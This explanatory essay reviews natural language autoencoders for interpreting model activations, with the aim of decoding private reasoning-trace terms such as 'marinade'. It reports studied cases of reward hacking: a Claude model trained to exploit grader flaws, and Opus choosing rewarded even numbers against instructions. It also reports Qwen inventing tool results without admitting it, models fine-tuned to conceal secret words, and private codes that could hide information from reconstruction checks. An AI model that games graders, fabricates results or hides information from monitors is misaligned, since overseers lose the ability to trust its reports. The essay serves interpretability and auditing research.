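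The descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model switched to it, and suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. A similar account of how "marinade" entered GPT-5's reasoning would be very useful, even if it didn't define the word.

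Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to Opus's own activation. This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

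However, the descriptions often include invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were true more often when they were about the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read descriptions mainly for their themes. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training improved reconstruction. But when *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

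NLAs also take a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. This matters less for private terms, because an experimenter can describe only the term and a few tokens around it.

### Could the verbalizer guess without the activation?

A verbalizer may produce a good description without using the activation. Li and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) by giving a verbalizer the original text instead of the activation. On some tasks, the activation didn't seem to add anything that the verbalizer couldn't get from the text. They also argue that a verbalizer can answer from its own knowledge, since it is a language model. A high score on such tasks therefore doesn't show that the verbalizer can reveal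 information that only the activation contains.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model with the full text would probably do well on all their basic tests. They used those tests to compare NLAs at different stages of training and didn't claim that the tasks needed an NLA. They also point out that their verbalizer sees only a single activation, not the text, so it has less to guess from.

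In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for things that the open model Qwen3-8B represents but can't or won't report. They collected 901 blog posts, 996 book excerpts from 1700 to 1920 and 849 English essays, and removed any that gave the answer away. Qwen had to guess the blogger's age group, the period of the book, or the essay writer's native language. It guessed from the text itself and, separately, from NLA descriptions of activations at four to eight points in the text. Each question had 32 wordings, and Qwen did better with the descriptions than with the text on almost all of them.

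So the descriptions provided information that Qwen couldn't report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model could have found the information there. If an NLA gave a good definition of "marinade", we would therefore need to compare it with a strong outside model's definition, as we would with GPT-5's own.

Another of their tests is harder to explain this way. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible to complete, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records". The judge wrongly flagged only about 1% of transcripts without an invention. The verbalizer might still have detected that the text looked made up, but the description at least revealed something that Qwen had left out of its answer.

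*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) offers the best reply to both of Li and colleagues' objections. The researchers used 20 fine-tuned versions of each of four open models, each trained to conceal a different secret word. The NLAs came from the original models, which had never learned the secret words, and the prompts never mentioned those words. The researchers subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. For most of the fine-tuned versions, the descriptions included the secret word. The best positions for recovering it were often before the start of the user's message, so the user's text couldn't have supplied the word.

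The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which the verbalizer produced for nearly every model. A researcher who finds "requirement" in descriptions of "marinade" should check how often the verbalizer produces "requirement" for unrelated activations.

A well-known success of NLAs is weaker evidence on this point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave investigating agents a Claude model that its developers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in a grader. Agents with an NLA could discover what the model had been trained to do without seeing the training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model and inherited its knowledge of those flaws. That knowledge helps an auditor, but makes it harder to tell whether a particular activation contained the information.

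### Using one NLA across training snapshots

Someone studying how "watchers" changed during o3's training would want to use the same NLA on several snapshots. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how well an NLA carries over to fine-tuned versions of its original model by having it rebuild their activations. The table gives the average change in FVE for the models with secret words.

| | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the secret |
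|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.075 | −0.309 |

Light fine-tuning did little harm except in Llama, where the losses were largest on the subject the training had changed. The original NLA was no longer usable with Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens.

o3's capabilities training was probably a much bigger change than teaching a model one secret word. An NLA fitted to an early snapshot might therefore describe "watchers" badly in a later one, and a reader could mistake the bad description for a new meaning. The experimenter should first check that the NLA still rebuilds activations for ordinary words.

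Training the NLA itself for longer doesn't always improve its descriptions either. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of Qwen's mathematical methods and of a book's period got worse after the first 100 of 500 training steps, even though reconstruction kept improving. When they rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Adding that reward only for a short final phase made the claims more accurate without making the descriptions vague.

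### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can earn a good reconstruction score while being wrong about what the activation does. Their example is a description that lists words the activation occurs on, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds the explanation that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the explanation would leave the score unchanged. A false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would also score well if its wording barely changed the reconstruction.

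A description of "marinade" might read "a noun after 'must ensure' in a coding task, marking a hard requirement". The words before the comma could be enough to rebuild the activation, so a high reconstruction score wouldn't be evidence that "marinade" marks a hard requirement.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth does affect the score. Deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the pattern was noisy and all of those claims were about the input text. Šekrst and Geld also point out that false claims on a related subject helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness rather than truth.

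Editing the descriptions also provides evidence. In a toy test, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and steered Opus with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two versions. It then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the activation affects the choice, but that the test doesn't show whether it represents a belief, an instruction or just a tendency to answer in a certain way. They recommend running such tests on a sample of the explanatory claims. If editing a claim doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the score doesn't support that claim.

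Denamganaï reaches a similar conclusion by treating the NLA as *emergent communication*, in which two artificial players develop signals to solve a task together. The verbalizer and reconstructor only have to rebuild one activation at a time, so their training doesn't reward descriptions for letting a person tell a true account from a false one that sounds similar.

To measure the difference, Denamganaï used 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then changed one or two claims to make up to eight false rivals for each account. Another model read the NLA's description and picked the account it supported. If $A$ is its score and $A_0$ is its score with a description from a different conversation, the gain is

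$$\text{gain} = \frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

For Qwen, $A$ was 0.615 and $A_0$ was 0.563, so the description closed only about 12% of the gap to a perfect score. For Gemma, it closed 26%. Reading the conversation itself closed 99.7%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% on Qwen for most of the methods tested. Neither the logit lens nor an activation oracle did better than the NLA at separating true accounts from close rivals, although Denamganaï asked the oracle only to "Describe this text."

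These results suggest that an NLA could easily show that "marinade" occurs in a passage about what a program must do, but might not show whether the word means "requirement" or "suggestion". The test may underestimate how well an NLA would do here, because it used one activation near the end of each conversation to check details from anywhere in it. The meaning of "marinade" should be easiest to find in the activations at the word itself.

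Denamganaï also tested whether a hint had caused Qwen or Gemma to choose a particular answer, which the conversation didn't reveal. Running the same question without the hint showed whether it had. A probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. So even if the descriptions of "marinade" don't mention a requirement, the activation may still contain that concept.

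Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are also cautious about relying on single descriptions. They use NLAs to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour, and in their case studies they checked those explanations with other methods, such as steering or searching the training data. A verbalizer's definition of "marinade" would need the same kind of confirmation.

### Comparing "marinade" with an ordinary word

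Nobody appears to have published an NLA's description of a private term in o3 or GPT-5. An experimenter with access to GPT-5's weights could train an NLA and apply it to "Now we also must ensure marinade". As with a probe, the description might reflect only the preceding words, "must ensure", so the experimenter should also apply the NLA to the same passage with ordinary words in place of "marinade".

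The table shows two possible results, with invented numbers for how often the description mentions something compulsory.

| Word in the passage | Result A | Result B |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Marinade" | 60% | 60% |
| "Requirement" | 66% | 63% |
| "Suggestion" | 22% | 58% |
| "Bicycle" | 18% | 57% |

Result A would suggest that "marinade" itself contributes the idea of a requirement. In result B, nearly all of that idea comes from the context, so the description of "marinade" is not evidence for the gloss, even if it sounds convincing.

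The percentages should come from many passages, because a hundred descriptions of one activation would mainly show how much the verbalizer's output varies. The verbalizer also tends to copy the last word of the text, so the experimenter should blank out that word in the descriptions before anyone grades them. Otherwise "requirement" would score highly simply because the verbalizer had copied it.

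A more direct method is to subtract the activation at "bicycle" from the one at "marinade" and describe the difference. Ideally, this removes what the shared context contributes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs can handle such arithmetic. When they combined activations in the pattern "king − man + woman", the descriptions named the expected word, here "queen", 80% to 87% of the time at the best position and almost never named the subtracted word. Subtracting the average activation over several ordinary nouns would be better than subtracting "bicycle" alone, because the difference might otherwise mostly reflect the absence of "bicycle".

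Verbalizers normally learn from whole activations, so the difference between two activations is unfamiliar input. After extra training on differences, Qwen's verbalizer named new secret words 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%, but Gemma's improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%. An experimenter should therefore test the method on pairs of ordinary words whose difference in meaning is known, such as "requirement" and "suggestion", before trusting it on a private term like "marinade".

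### When the description uses the wrong words

GPT-5 may use "marinade" for a concept with no English word, perhaps something between setting a condition and planning how to meet it. The verbalizer has learned to write English summaries and would probably choose the nearest familiar idea, such as "requirement". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words.

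If the NLA's reconstruction error were much higher at "marinade" than at ordinary nouns in the same traces, its descriptions of the "marinade" activations would probably be missing something. The gap could also mean that the NLA was trained on too few reasoning traces, since about 95% of the text used for Anthropic's NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining data. Training the NLA on GPT-5's traces would help rule this out.

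The opposite risk is that the description uses the private vocabulary. A verbalizer for GPT-5 would start as a copy of GPT-5 and might write that the model "needs to ensure marinade". The reconstructor, another copy, could recover the activation from that phrase, so the description could score highly even though a human reader would learn nothing from it. An ordinary-looking word such as "watchers" would be worse, because the reader might not notice that it has a private meaning.

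Denamganaï proves that the reconstruction score can't detect a private code. Let $\sigma$ be any rule that replaces each possible description with a different one in a reversible way. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor $R$ reverses it before reading, the rebuilt activation stays the same:

$$R(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))) = R(z).$$

The two models could exchange "requirement" and "suggestion" throughout and keep exactly the same score.

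To look for such codes in practice, Denamganaï gave each NLA's descriptions to the other NLA's reconstructor. On Qwen's descriptions, Qwen's own reconstructor was no better than Gemma's at telling true ones from false ones. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did 12.2 percentage points better than Qwen's when the true descriptions kept their original wording, which suggests that the two parts of Gemma's NLA shared some conventions. When the true descriptions were paraphrased, it did 18 points worse than Qwen's, and Denamganaï couldn't explain the reversal.

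A simpler check is to paraphrase the descriptions. If another model rewrites a description in different words and the reconstructor still rebuilds the activation well, the information probably lies in the description's ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing, reordering the paragraphs and translating into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and that the loss didn't grow during training. The test can't catch every code. If the describing model and the reconstructor used all the words for a requirement to mean a suggestion, and vice versa, a paraphrase would preserve the swap. Such a swap is unlikely in an NLA that started from ordinary English.

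A translation could also leave the private term in place, since the French for "marinade" is "marinade". The experimenter should replace the word explicitly, with "requirement" in one copy of the description and "bicycle" in another. If the reconstructor does as well with "requirement" as with "marinade" but worse with "bicycle", then "marinade" meant roughly "requirement" in the description. If all three versions do equally well, the reconstructor did not need the word.
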